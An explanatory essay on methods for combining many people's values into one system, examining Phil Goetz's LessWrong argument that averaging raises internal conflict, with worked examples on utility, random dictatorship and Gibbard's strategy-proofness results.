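# Combining many people's values: faithful representation or ease of optimisation

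## Two criteria for combining values

Combining values means turning the values of several people into a single set that somebody can act on. A family does this when it chooses a holiday, and a government does it when it weighs one group's gains against another's losses. People who choose the goals of an AI system that will serve many people face the same task. Social choice theory studies the methods for doing this. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern, axiomatic form in 1951.

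A combined set of values can be good because it faithfully represents the people it came from, or because it is easy to optimise. "Easy to optimise" can mean several things.

### Utility functions and value systems

A utility function gives a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains where the numbers come from with three holiday destinations. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order would record that much, but they would leave open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, one offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose this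 happens when the lottery gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then scores

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

The left-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's score times its probability. Frank Ramsey suggested the procedure in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944 and proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet a short list of conditions, the agent behaves as though maximising the expected value of some such function. Two of the conditions are that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences do not run in a circle. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, after which the cycle can start again.

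Scores that record only the order of outcomes are not enough to compare gambles by their expected scores. For example, a coin toss between outcomes scored 2 and 4 has a higher expected score than one between outcomes scored 0 and 5 (3 against 2.5). But if only the order counts, the best outcome could just as well be scored 10, which would raise the second toss's expected score to 5 and reverse the ranking. The lottery procedure prevents this by fixing the gaps between the scores.

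The scale's starting point and unit are arbitrary. On a scale that ran from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would score 4, and the traveller would make the same choices. So the scores alone can't be used to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Two travellers may have identical scores even though one longs for Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

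A value system is a set of values together with how strongly an agent holds each one, such as thrift at 0.8 and hospitality at 0.6. It does not score outcomes by itself. To use it to rank a dinner for twelve against a quiet evening, someone must first decide how far each option serves thrift and hospitality.

Writing down either kind of description for a real person takes some interpretation. Many economists treat preferences as only patterns of choice, while most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain the choices. Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed this difficulty in *Ethics is not geometry*. Suppose a researcher interviews Fred, writes a utility function for him, and then watches him depart from it, always in the same direction. Fred may have a bias, or he may have a preference that the interview missed.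 Goetz thought there was no principled way to tell which, because values, habits of reasoning and surroundings jointly produce a person's behaviour. If he is right, anyone who claims to represent Fred must first decide what in Fred deserves to be represented.

### What goes in and what comes out

The members of a combination are the people or agents whose values it combines. A method of combination takes an input from each member and returns one output for the group, called the combined value system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the inputs range from votes and rankings to measurements of welfare, and the outputs range from a single decision to a complete ranking of the options. Formally, any table that pairs every possible set of inputs with an output counts as an aggregation rule, including dictatorship, which always returns the vote of one particular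 member.

There are many such rules even in tiny cases. Two members who each vote for one of two options can produce four patterns of votes. If a rule can assign each pattern either option or a tie, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, and with a third member there are 3⁸ = 6,561. Most of them are absurd, but explaining why requires some standard for judging them.

Some sensible-looking rules produce a result that no agent could maximise. Suppose a third of a group ranks the options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because x would need a higher number than y, y than z, and z than x. Condorcet described this problem in 1785. One can avoid it by asking the members for utility functions instead of rankings and combining those,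 for instance by averaging them.

### The two criteria

A combined value system is good under the representation criterion to the degree that it reflects each member's values. Under the conflict-minimisation criterion, it is good to the degree that its own values do not conflict with each other. Somebody could apply this second criterion without knowing who the members were, because it depends only on the combined system.

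Both criteria came up in a discussion on LessWrong in 2010. Several people had suggested averaging values as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That April, Goetz argued against averaging because, in his model of values as a network, the average tends to contain more internal conflict than the value system of a randomly chosen member. A commenter replied that a group looking for a utility function should want the one that best represents its members, however hard it is to maximise.

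A case with two people and three options is enough to show the disagreement. Ana and Ben are choosing where to spend a week away together. X is a cabin in the mountains, which is Ana's favourite and Ben's last choice. Y is a hotel by the sea, which is Ben's favourite and Ana's last choice. Z is a lake with hills behind it.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
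| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The 0.7 has the same meaning as Bangkok's score. Ana is indifferent between the lake for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the mountains with a 30 per cent chance of the sea, and Ben feels the same with the mountains and the sea swapped. The last column also depends on the assumption that Ana's step from 0 to 1 counts as much as Ben's, and their preferences cannot establish this.

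The average function picks Z, the lake, which gives each member 0.7. The alternative in Goetz's argument was to adopt one member's values whole. The even-handed way to do that is random dictatorship, which draws one member by lot and follows only that member's values. If Ana is drawn they go to the mountains, and if Ben is drawn they go to the sea, so before the draw each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In this example, averaging therefore does better by the representation criterion, whether measured by the total (1.4 against 1), the worse-off member's value (0.7 against 0 after the draw) or each member's expected value (0.7 against 0.5). The lot is also fair in the sense that it treats Ana and Ben equally, but both would prefer the lake to taking part in the draw.

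The Pareto condition, which social choice theorists place on almost any method, is that if every member prefers one option to another, the combined value system must too. Random dictatorship violates this condition before the draw, because Ana and Ben both prefer the lake for certain to a coin toss between mountains and sea. It no longer does so after the draw, because the winner prefers the result to the lake. A permanent dictatorship of Ana would always satisfy the condition, since Ana prefers whatever both members prefer. The condition is therefore a weak form of representation, because a method can satisfy it while ignoring Ben entirely.

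Some people doubt that it should be applied to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that two men may both want to fight a duel because each overrates his own chances, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. This doubt does not apply to Ana and Ben, because they agree about the odds of a fair coin.

The example also depends on how much Ana and Ben like the lake. Their rankings alone can't settle the choice, because they disagree about every pair of options and a majority vote between any two ends in a tie. If both gave the lake 0.1, their rankings would not change, but the average function would put the lake last and both would prefer the coin toss. The lake beats the coin toss only if they score it above 0.5.

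### Three meanings of "simple to optimise"

Goetz wrote about conflict between values, while the commenter wrote about how hard a function is to maximise. These are different properties, and "simple to optimise" can refer to either of them or to a third.

It can mean that the system has few internal conflicts, in that its values mostly recommend the same actions. Goetz cared about this partly for a practical reason. He wrote in *Ethics is not geometry* that conflicting preferences make action difficult, and he guessed that the basic operations of neurons work to reduce such conflicts. The average of Ana's and Ben's functions does badly by this measure. It contains the wishes of both at half strength, and their scores across the three options have a correlation of about −0.9, where −1 would be perfect opposition. The function of whoever wins the draw contains only one person's wishes. Similarly,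 *why you must maximize expected utility* offers dictatorship as a way out of a group's inconsistencies, because a dictator leaves the group with one perfectly coherent set of preferences.

The phrase can also mean that the function has a high attainable value, which is the highest score any available option gets on it. Ana's function reaches 1 in the mountains and Ben's reaches 1 at the sea, so whichever function is drawn can be fully satisfied. The average function never exceeds 0.7.

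Random dictatorship thus does better than averaging on conflict and attainable value but worse on representation, so the two methods rank in opposite orders on the two criteria. The lake is a good outcome for both members, but it satisfies the function used to choose it only moderately well.

The comparison of 0.7 with 1 depends on keeping the members' scale. Multiplying the average function by 5 and subtracting 2.5 gives the mountains and the sea a score of 0 and the lake a score of 1. The new function expresses the same preferences in every choice and every lottery, but its attainable value is now as high as Ana's. Rescaling doesn't change the fact that neither member gets a first choice.

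A third meaning is that finding the best option takes little computation. Writers on group decisions have long favoured methods that are easy to handle. In 1976 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney published axioms under which a group may merge its members' utility functions by a linear combination, giving each a weight and adding them. *A Comment on Keeney's Group Utility Axioms* welcomed the result as "very handy", especially because the linear combination is probably the easiest possible method to study. This convenience for the analyst is related to ease of computation but differs from it, because a method that is simple to write down and study may still leave a hard search for the best option. With only three options, the search is trivial, and Ana and Ben can read the answer off the table whichever method they use.

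The three properties can vary separately. Suppose the lake scored 1 with both members. Their wishes would still conflict over the mountains and the sea, with a correlation of −0.5 across the three options, yet the average function would now reach 1 as well. The combined system would contain conflict, but neither member would lose anything by it. Suppose instead that the lake scores 0.7, Ana decides alone and the mountain road is closed. Her value system contains no conflict with Ben's wishes, because it does not include them, but the highest score it can attain is 0.7, the same as the average.

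The amount of computation a choice requires varies separately from the number of values involved and how much they conflict. A courier who cares only about the length of the route has one value and no conflict, but a round trip through fifty towns has about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes, and no known method always finds the shortest without the work growing explosively as towns are added. A host who is torn between thrift and hospitality when choosing between two restaurants has only one comparison to make.

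## Internal conflict and the case against averaging

A host torn between thrift and hospitality has some internal conflict, but comparing the amount of conflict in two value systems requires a measure. Goetz used one to argue against averaging. He concluded that the average system has more internal conflict than the members' own systems and is also less stable, so whoever adopts it will probably drift away from it. He thought the instability mattered more than the conflict to supporters of coherent extrapolated volition, because they need values that last, whereas inconsistency might be only a computational inconvenience.

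Both conclusions rested on Goetz's intuition that some process has fitted a person's values to each other, and that averaging undoes the fit.

### Values as a network

In Goetz's model, a value system is a network with one node for each value and a connection between every pair of nodes. Each node has a strength between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight between −1 and 1, which is the correlation between what the two values recommend. The weight is 1 if the values always recommend the same action, −1 if they always recommend opposite actions, and 0 if they are unrelated. The environment sets the weights. Thrift and hospitality, for example, conflict where food is expensive but hardly conflict where it is free. People who share an environment therefore differ only in the strengths of their values.

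To find the internal conflict (IC), one multiplies the two strengths and the weight for each pair of values, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

IC = −Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

Here vᵢ is the strength of value i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between values i and j, and the sum counts each pair of different values once. If a host holds thrift at 0.8 and hospitality at 0.6, and the weight between them is −0.5, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the weight were 0.5, the result would be −0.24. Values that support each other therefore score below zero, and lower scores are better.

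The same formula gives the energy of certain magnetic materials and of the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield analysed in 1982. Each unit in the network switches on or off in response to the others. No switch raises the energy, and the network settles into a state whose energy no single switch can lower. Goetz supposed that evolution and reflection do something similar to human values. *Ethics is not geometry* describes preferences as a network that the environment can push into any of many stable configurations. Its examples are the Catholic, the Nazi and the tolerant cosmopolitan.

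A commenter asked how a value recommends anything, and whether each value picks an action at every moment and the values then vote. Goetz replied that an observer could watch an agent for a while, note the outcomes of its actions, and count how often two values would favour opposite outcomes. He said he wasn't trying to describe how a mind works. Watching real behaviour usefully makes common outcomes count for more than rare ones, but it also makes the weights depend on whose behaviour the observer watches. A vegetarian and a butcher meet different outcomes and might yield different weights, yet comparing members with their average requires a single set.

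### The average and the patchwork

Averaging several value systems means taking, for each value, the mean of the strengths that the members give it. If thrift has a strength of 0.9 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, its strength in the average system is 0.6.

Goetz compared this with a value system assembled piece by piece. For each value, somebody draws a member at random and copies how strongly that member holds it. Thrift might come from Ana, hospitality from Ben and courage from Ana again.

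The expected conflict of a patchwork equals the conflict of the average. For any two values i and j, let mᵢ and mⱼ be their mean strengths across the members. The patchwork's two strengths are drawn separately, so their expected product is mᵢmⱼ. Multiplying by −wᵢⱼ and summing over all pairs gives −Σ wᵢⱼ mᵢ mⱼ, which is also the conflict of the average system.

The rest of Goetz's argument assumed that real value systems contain less conflict than patchworks, because evolution or introspection has improved them at least a little. If so, they also contain less conflict than the average system, and a member picked at random can be expected to do better than the average. To defend the premise, he considered an agent in which a slight change of circumstances makes a different value dominant. Such an agent would take unrelated actions in nearly identical situations, which should usually harm it,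 so evolution should select against this kind of conflict. He rejected the view that values are by definition things an agent never changes, because people don't ordinarily use the word that way.

Some algebra shows what the premise amounts to. The members' average conflict is −Σ wᵢⱼ × (mean of vᵢvⱼ), and the conflict of the average is −Σ wᵢⱼ mᵢ mⱼ. Subtracting one from the other gives

conflict of the average − average conflict = Σ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

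where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two strengths across the members, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Covariance is positive when members who hold one value strongly tend to hold the other strongly too, and negative when they tend to hold one or the other. So averaging raises conflict if people, on the whole, combine values that agree and choose between values that clash.

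Averaging lowers conflict if people who hold one of two clashing values tend to hold the other too. Suppose the weight between two values is −0.5, and one member holds both at full strength while another holds neither. The members' conflicts are 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The average system holds each value at 0.5, so its conflict is 0.125. The algebra allows such a group, although Goetz's premise excludes it.

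His evidence that real people are better organised was mostly political. He wrote that one seldom finds a country where the conservatives favour peace and the liberals favour war, and that he seldom met vegetarians who opposed welfare or loggers who campaigned for animal rights. He admitted that people's wish to be consistent was only one possible explanation. Political competition may tend to produce two parties, or parties may form along whichever line divides opinion most, and some such line always exists.

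The choice of explanation matters because clusters of opinion show only the covariances. If vegetarianism and support for welfare go together just because the same party happens to favour both, and they rarely bear on the same decision, then the weight between them is close to 0 and averaging them adds almost no conflict. Testing the premise would require measuring the weights separately, from what the values recommend, and Goetz offered no such measurements.

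### Stability and the three-value example

A value system is stable, in Goetz's sense, if no small change to its strengths would lower its conflict. He reasoned that people's existing value systems are probably stable, since evolution or the people themselves would already have made any small change that helped. Averaging would then be reasonable only if the average of stable systems were also stable. He showed that it need not be with an example of three values, where the weight is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and −1 between A and C.

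| Value system | A | B | C | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second member | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Average with A raised to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The arithmetic is correct and agrees with the covariance formula. Only A and C vary between the members. Their covariance is −0.25, and multiplying it by their weight of −1 gives the difference of 0.25.

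The weights, however, cannot be correlations. If A's recommendations always match B's, and B's always match C's, then A's must also match C's, but in the example A's and C's always conflict. Mathematically, a table of correlations can't have a negative determinant. For three values with weights a, b and c, the determinant is 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c², which here is 1 − 2 − 3 = −4.

The two members are not firmly stable either. Raising A from 0 to 1 in the first member's system and then lowering C from 1 to 0 produces the second member's system, and the conflict stays at −1 throughout. The two therefore lie on a plateau, and a small push could start either of them drifting along it.

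Different weights fix both faults. Let A be thrift, B a fondness for home cooking and C hospitality. Home cooking costs less than a restaurant and is friendlier than a takeaway, so thrift and hospitality each have a weight of 0.3 with it. Their weight with each other is −0.8. The determinant is now 1 − 0.144 − 0.82 = 0.036, which is positive, so these weights can be correlations.

| Value system | Thrift | Home cooking | Hospitality | Internal conflict |
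|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitable member | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Thrifty member | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Patchwork with neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patchwork with both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Both members are now at strict optima, so any small change to either one would increase its conflict. If the hospitable member took on 0.1 of thrift, its conflict would rise by 0.05, and if it gave up 0.1 of either other value, its conflict would rise by 0.03. A patchwork is equally likely to match any of the first four rows, whose mean conflict is −0.1, the same as the average system's.

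The average is unstable. Lowering its thrift by 0.1 reduces conflict from −0.1 to −0.11. As thrift keeps falling, raising hospitality soon reduces conflict too, and the process ends at the hospitable member's system. If hospitality falls first, the process ends at the thrifty member's system. An agent that started from the average and tried to reduce its conflict would therefore end up with only one member's values.

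Goetz's formula implies that if two members are at different strict optima, the average of their systems can't be an optimum. This is stronger than his own claim, which was only that an average could be stable by chance. Along a straight line from one member's system to the other's, conflict must rise at the start and be falling at the end. Since conflict follows a parabola along any such line, the parabola must open downward, so the midpoint can't be an optimum and conflict there is higher than the mean of the two ends. The same holds for the average of any number of members, provided they are not all alike.

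This stronger result has a drawback. Conflict changes at a constant rate as one strength changes and the others stay fixed. A strength between 0 and 1 can therefore always move up or down without raising conflict, so a person at a strict optimum must hold every value completely or not at all. The host with thrift at 0.8 and hospitality at 0.6 is not at a strict optimum. Either most people aren't at one, or something that Goetz's model leaves out keeps their values moderate.

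One commenter doubted that optima deserved any special trust. His example was the wave cos(2.02πx) between x = −½ and x = ½, where higher is better. It has a peak of height 1 in the middle and a peak at each edge, where the wave has just begun to rise from its lowest point and is still close to −1. The mean height of the three peaks is −0.33, below the wave's average of −0.01, but the average of their positions is the middle, which is the best point. Goetz objected that the example exploits the edges, but he conceded that such landscapes exist. He added that he had compared members only with patchworks of themselves, not with the whole space of possible value systems.

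That was a fair answer for the first conclusion. The commenter had a point about the second, since an average of optima can be an optimum in some landscapes. Goetz's measure rules this out for strict optima, but only because of its particular form.

Other ways of mixing can avoid the instability of averaging. In a Hopfield network that stores three patterns, setting each unit to its majority value across the three can produce a stable state, even though the network never stored that pattern.

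### Counting each value's agreement with itself

Goetz described his measure as a sum over pairs of values, but in his algebra he wrote a sum over all i and all j. Read literally, that includes the pairing of each value with itself, at a correlation of 1. It also counts every other pair twice. Halving the total restores the pairs to their original size, and gives a fuller measure:

full measure = IC − ½ Σ vᵢ²

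This version can be interpreted by supposing that each value scores every option, with the scores scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's overall recommendation for an option is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by the strength of its value. The full measure is minus half the variance of the overall recommendation across options, so it is lower, which is better, when the value system strongly favours some options and strongly opposes others.

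Under averaging, each option gets the mean of the members' overall recommendations. The variance of a mean is never greater than the mean of the variances, so the average system never scores better than its members do on average, whoever the members are. Mathematically, a valid table of correlations makes the full measure concave.

The two members from the earlier example, one holding both of two clashing values and the other neither, show the effect. On Goetz's pairwise measure, averaging lowered their score from a mean of 0.25 to 0.125. On the full measure, they score −0.5 and 0, a mean of −0.25, while their averaged values score −0.125, which is worse. The thrifty member and the hospitable member each score −1.3 on that measure, and their averaged values score −0.85, which is also worse.

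So if one counts each value's agreement with itself, the result is not evidence that the members' values were well adapted, because averaging would raise the score whether evolution had refined those values or they had been chosen at random. The pairwise measure is more informative because its difference can be positive or negative.

But there is a good reason to prefer the full measure. An agent whose only value is thrift, at strength 1, has a full measure of −0.5 and a pairwise conflict of 0. If we relabel half of that value as frugality, giving each half a strength of 0.5 and setting the weight between them to 1, the agent's recommendations and full measure stay the same. Its pairwise conflict falls to −0.25, only because one value now has two names. Goetz's argument therefore has a problem whichever measure we use, since the pairwise measure depends on how we list the values and the average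 is mathematically certain to lose on the full measure.

### Whether conflict is a fault

Goetz's argument also depended on internal conflict being bad. A commenter tested this with the example of a shopper who prefers large loaves to small ones and cheap loaves to expensive ones. Large loaves cost more, so the two preferences clash. If the weight between them is −0.6 and the shopper holds both at full strength, the conflict is 0.6. The shopper could reduce it to 0 by no longer caring about size, or about price, but it would be odd to give up either preference just to remove the conflict.

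Others in the discussion suggested finding out why the shopper wants a large loaf. A shopper who wants fewer trips can buy six cheap loaves and freeze five, and one who wants calories can compare loaves by calories per dollar. Another commenter thought that some conflict would remain, and that the shopper should make the best trade-off available and keep wanting both.

Goetz agreed that people shouldn't routinely change their values when they could change their environment. But he thought people do revise the values they would state in a sentence, as when they become vegetarian or give up smoking. He considered reducing conflict in a network a good model of how they do this. He left open whether there are deeper values that never change.

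He also said he had been thinking of a different kind of case, such as a soldier who tries to be a Christian and love his enemies. Size and price vary continuously, so a shopper can calculate the best balance, but moral rules often say that something is always wrong, and reasoning from several such rules can go round in circles or reach several answers. The commenter found this suspicious, because it meant giving up the claim in simple cases and keeping it in cases too complicated for anyone to check. Another participant defended Goetz, arguing that moral values probably are discontinuous. Even if that is right, Goetz's measure doesn't capture the difference. It contains only strengths and correlations, so it assigns the same conflict to a shopper and a soldier with the same numbers.

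When pressed for his reasons, Goetz said that agents with a lot of conflict are a nuisance to build because they waver between behaviours and are hard to debug, though designers have ways of dealing with this. He also claimed that value systems with high conflict tend to resemble conservative religious ones, in which people add arbitrary rules to evolved values and suffer for it. A commenter replied that the whole description applied equally well to liberal values, which the commenter liked anyway. Goetz agreed and wondered whether tribal ethics might have the least conflict.

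Low conflict does not guarantee good values, as the Nazi configuration on Goetz's list shows. Another commenter gave the example of a perfectly consistent imaginary AI that values only paperclips. This AI scores 0 on Goetz's pairwise measure because a single value makes no pairs, but a large set of mutually supporting values would score far lower, however objectionable they were.

Some of the coherence in people's values may also come from bias. A commenter gave the example of abortion, where one side thinks that abortion terribly harms an unborn child and that a ban would be no great hardship to women, while the other side thinks the reverse. Each view is coherent. If concern for the child and concern for the woman have a weight of −0.8 between them, and each side holds only one of them, both sides have a conflict of 0 and their average has a conflict of 0.2. But only the average takes both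 concerns into account. The commenter suggested that people often reach coherent views through group polarisation, or through the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything associated with it. If so, some of the conflict that averaging creates consists of considerations that each side had conveniently stopped noticing. Goetz's premise that low conflict is a sign of adaptation doesn't distinguish coherence produced by bias from wisdom. His best evidence would be conflicts that people had resolved well, but as one participant remarked, nobody is aware of those any more.

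Even if conflict is bad, a random member isn't necessarily a better choice than the average, because the draw involves a risk. In the cooking example, suppose one member is the hospitable one, with a conflict of −0.3, and the other holds all three values at full strength, with a conflict of 0.2. The members differ in only one value, so every covariance is 0 and the average system has a conflict of −0.05, the mean of theirs. Anyone who minds a badly conflicted system more than they welcome a harmonious one would choose the average. Goetz foresaw this reply and called it irrational, but it is irrational only if utility equals minus the conflict, as he had stipulated. Under expected utility theory, an agent can rationally dislike each further unit of conflict more than the last, just as people can rationally insure their houses.

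### Independent values and ensemble methods

Another objection concerned the premise that evolved value systems have low conflict. A commenter argued that if two values nearly always lead to the same choice, an agent may as well drop one of them. Uncorrelated values carry more information, so evolution should produce value systems with a conflict near 0 rather than far below it. Goetz thought this was a good point about deep values, but said his argument applied to surface values, the kind people would list if asked.

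Goetz therefore made an exception for values that are truly independent. Researchers might find these by factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated answers by a few underlying variables. Psychologists have used it to reduce thousands of questionnaire answers to five broad personality traits. Goetz drew the analogy with personality traits in *Ethics is not geometry* and concluded that a person's true values are by definition independent of each other. Independence matters because, in the covariance formula, a pair of values adds nothing to the difference if either its weight or its covariance is 0.

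Goetz doubted that anyone could complete such an analysis. Principal component analysis, a related technique, always yields uncorrelated variables, whether or not they mean anything. He expected that the first dozen might be meaningful and the next thousand would just fit noise, so averaging would still raise conflict, though by much less.

The exception weakens Goetz's case against averaging more than he acknowledged. Principal components are weighted sums of the original values, so averaging the members produces the same combined value system whether they are described by the original values or by the components. The choice of description changes only the system's score, and therefore the verdict on averaging. Goetz also held that true values are independent by definition. If they are, his case applies only to surface values.

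Goetz also considered an apparent counterexample to his claim that averaging harms value systems. In machine learning, ensemble methods combine the predictions of several classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, and usually outperform the individual classifiers. He answered that the classifiers all have the same goal, so combining them is like asking many people with the same values to vote on what to do.

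The arithmetic supports him. When several forecasters predict a number, the squared error of their mean prediction equals their average squared error minus the spread of the predictions. With value systems, the full measure of the average equals the members' average plus half the spread of their recommendations. Spread helps in forecasting because the forecasters aim at one target and their errors partly cancel. When people want different things, averaging cancels what they want rather than their errors. Still, some disagreements about values may be mistakes about how to reach a shared goal, as when two parents differ over which school will make their child happier, and averaging could help with those.

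Goetz conceded in the end that it would be too simple to say more consistency is always better. Conflicting values may let an agent draw finer distinctions between situations, and so make better use of what it knows. But he still worried that averaging might add complexity without adding information. He argued that a typical person's value system has had to suit that person's abilities and surroundings. He concluded that a combined system with more complicated boundaries between its choices, built from no more information, is probably fitting noise. He expected more internal conflict to make those boundaries more complicated, but knew of no result showing that it does.

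Goetz therefore fell back on a weaker claim. If people's value systems have adapted to their circumstances, a method of combining them that consistently raises or lowers their level of conflict is cause for concern. On this version, a combined value system with unusually little conflict would be as suspect as one with unusually much. The standard is now whether the combined system resembles the members' own systems in its level of conflict, which is closer to the representation criterion than to Goetz's original criterion of low conflict.

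## Is being easy to satisfy a reason to adopt a value system?

Even Goetz's weaker claim assumed that a group has some reason to care how much its combined values conflict. One commenter in the 2010 discussion denied this. A utility function describes what an agent wants, and the agent uses it to find actions that bring those things about. An agent that swaps its function for one that is easier to satisfy will get higher scores, but the scores will measure something else, and the agent will be no closer to what it originally wanted.

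The commenter supported this with a reductio. If the aim were to have a well-satisfied utility function, one could assign infinite utility to every state of the universe. Giving every state the same finite utility would work too. Suppose Ana adopts a function that gives the mountains, the sea and the lake a score of 1 each. The function reaches its maximum wherever she goes, so it can't help her choose, even though she would still rather be in the mountains.

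The commenter therefore wanted a group's utility function to represent its members, allowing for their relative negotiating power. Conflict between the members' values doesn't rule out such a function, because utility functions are meant to determine how much of one good to give up for another.

Another participant defended Goetz and asked where he had proposed choosing a function because it was easy to maximise. The commenter answered that the only reason they could see to look for a combination with little conflict was that it would let the group avoid trade-offs.

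The defender had a point, because conflict and attainable value are different properties and the reductio, as stated, applies only to attainable value. An agent that is indifferent to everything has no values in its network, so its conflict is 0, and a set of mutually supporting values scores better than that. But a similar argument works against Goetz's own measure. Suppose everyone in a household holds thrift, home cooking and hospitality at full strength. With the weights from the cooking example, each member has a conflict of 0.2, so the average is also 0.2. If they all dropped hospitality, the average would fall to −0.3. If low conflict were reason enough to adopt a value system, the household should therefore give up hospitality, even though every member values it as much as the model allows.

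Goetz did not recommend this. He compared the average only with the members' own systems and with patchworks of them. But his measure gives no reason to exclude tidier systems. The members' systems are the natural candidates because somebody in the group holds them, which is a reason based on representation.

A different commenter found it hard to accept any measure of a value system's quality that ignored how far the system agreed with the commenter's own values. Goetz replied that this just asserted those values. That objection is fair when one person is grading everyone else, but it is weaker when a group is combining its members' values, because the group wants a result that agrees with those values.

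The defender also objected that the commenter was reasoning about ideally rational agents, whereas the people whose values an AI might adopt are not ideally rational. The commenter responded by asking whether ideally rational advisers, each wanting one imperfect agent to succeed by that agent's own fixed utility function, would tell those agents to combine their values in Goetz's way. This is a good test because it takes the agents' limitations into account while still judging the result by what the agents want.

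### Why one member always looks easier to satisfy

Ana's and Ben's functions can each reach 1, while their average reaches only 0.7. Something similar happens in every group. Let u be Ana's function and w be Ben's, and let V stand for attainable value. For any option x,

½u(x) + ½w(x) ≤ ½V(u) + ½V(w)

because no option scores above V(u) with Ana or above V(w) with Ben. This is true of every option, so it is true of the one that the average function ranks first. Therefore

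V(average) ≤ ½V(u) + ½V(w)

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property convex. The proof works for any number of members and any positive weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when some option is every member's favourite.

If all the members' functions have the same top score, say 1, no mixture of them can exceed 1, and each member's own function reaches it. So a dictator never does worse on this test than a compromise, and does better unless the members share a favourite. If the top scores differ, the test favours whoever has the highest. Suppose a landslide closes the mountain road, and Ana's function can now reach only 0.7 while Ben's still reaches 1. The test then selects Ben, even though the landslide has no bearing on whose wishes matter more.

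The inequality follows from the definition of a maximum and would hold even if the members' values were random. A lower attainable value is therefore not evidence that averaging has damaged anything. The shortfall of 0.3 measures only how far Ana and Ben are from having a common favourite.

The comparison comes out the other way if one asks how well the members do by their own functions. The option that the average function ranks first has, by definition, the highest mean score of any option, so following one member's wishes can't produce a higher mean. Putting the two facts together gives

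mean score under an equal draw ≤ mean score under the average ≤ mean of the members' attainable values

For Ana and Ben, the inequality is 0.5 ≤ 0.7 ≤ 1. The 0.7 is lower than the 1 each could have by holidaying separately, but they are going together.

### Drawing a member by lot

Besides low conflict and equal treatment, random dictatorship has the merit that nobody gains by lying. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied schemes in which people's rankings of the options determine each option's probability of winning. Random dictatorship is one such scheme, which draws one ballot at random and adopts the option ranked first on it. A ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then its top option wins, so voters have no reason to rank anything above their real favourite.

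Averaging has no such protection against lying. Suppose Ana and Ben also consider a village in the hills, which Ana scores at 0.9 and Ben at 0.4. If both are honest, the lake wins with an average of 0.7 against the village's 0.65. If Ana falsely scores the lake at 0.5, its average falls to 0.6 and the village wins. Ana's true score for the outcome rises from 0.7 to 0.9, while Ben's falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A combined function based on false reports represents the members badly, so resistance to lying is a merit under the representation criterion too.

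Gibbard proved that if nobody can ever gain by lying, the scheme must be a lottery over very crude procedures, each of which either lets one person's ballot determine the result or allows only two fixed options to win. If there are at least three options and the scheme must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, it must pick a dictator at random, possibly with unequal chances. Only a permanent dictator meets the stricter requirement that no other lottery be better for everyone than the one the scheme produces. Ana and Ben's coin toss fails this requirement because of the lake. Gibbard considered all these lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Aanund Hylland later showed that the result about randomly chosen dictators still holds when ballots include utilities as well as rankings.

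Another of Gibbard's truthful schemes draws two options from the hat and lets a majority choose between them. Ana and Ben would tie on every pair. If a coin breaks the ties, each of the three original options wins a third of the time, so Ana and Ben can each expect (1 + 0.7 + 0)/3, or about 0.57. That is more than the 0.5 they get from drawing a dictator, because the lake can now win. But both options drawn may be ones that everybody dislikes.

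Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, which is rarely true when people choose among many. If Ana is randomly chosen to decide and doesn't mind which of two cabins they rent, a careless rule might pick the one Ben hates. The natural fix is to let Ben break her ties, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

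Losing compromises like the lake matters more as a group grows. For Ana and Ben, a compromise had to score above 0.5 to beat the draw. If a hundred people each have a different favourite and score everyone else's favourite at 0, each can expect only 0.01 from the draw, so they would all prefer any option that they all score above 0.01. They don't need a common scale to agree on this, since each person compares the compromise with the draw using their own scores. Members of a large faction need a better compromise, because someone who shares a favourite with 60 per cent of the group can already expect at least 0.6 from the draw.

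### Fitting desires to what can be had

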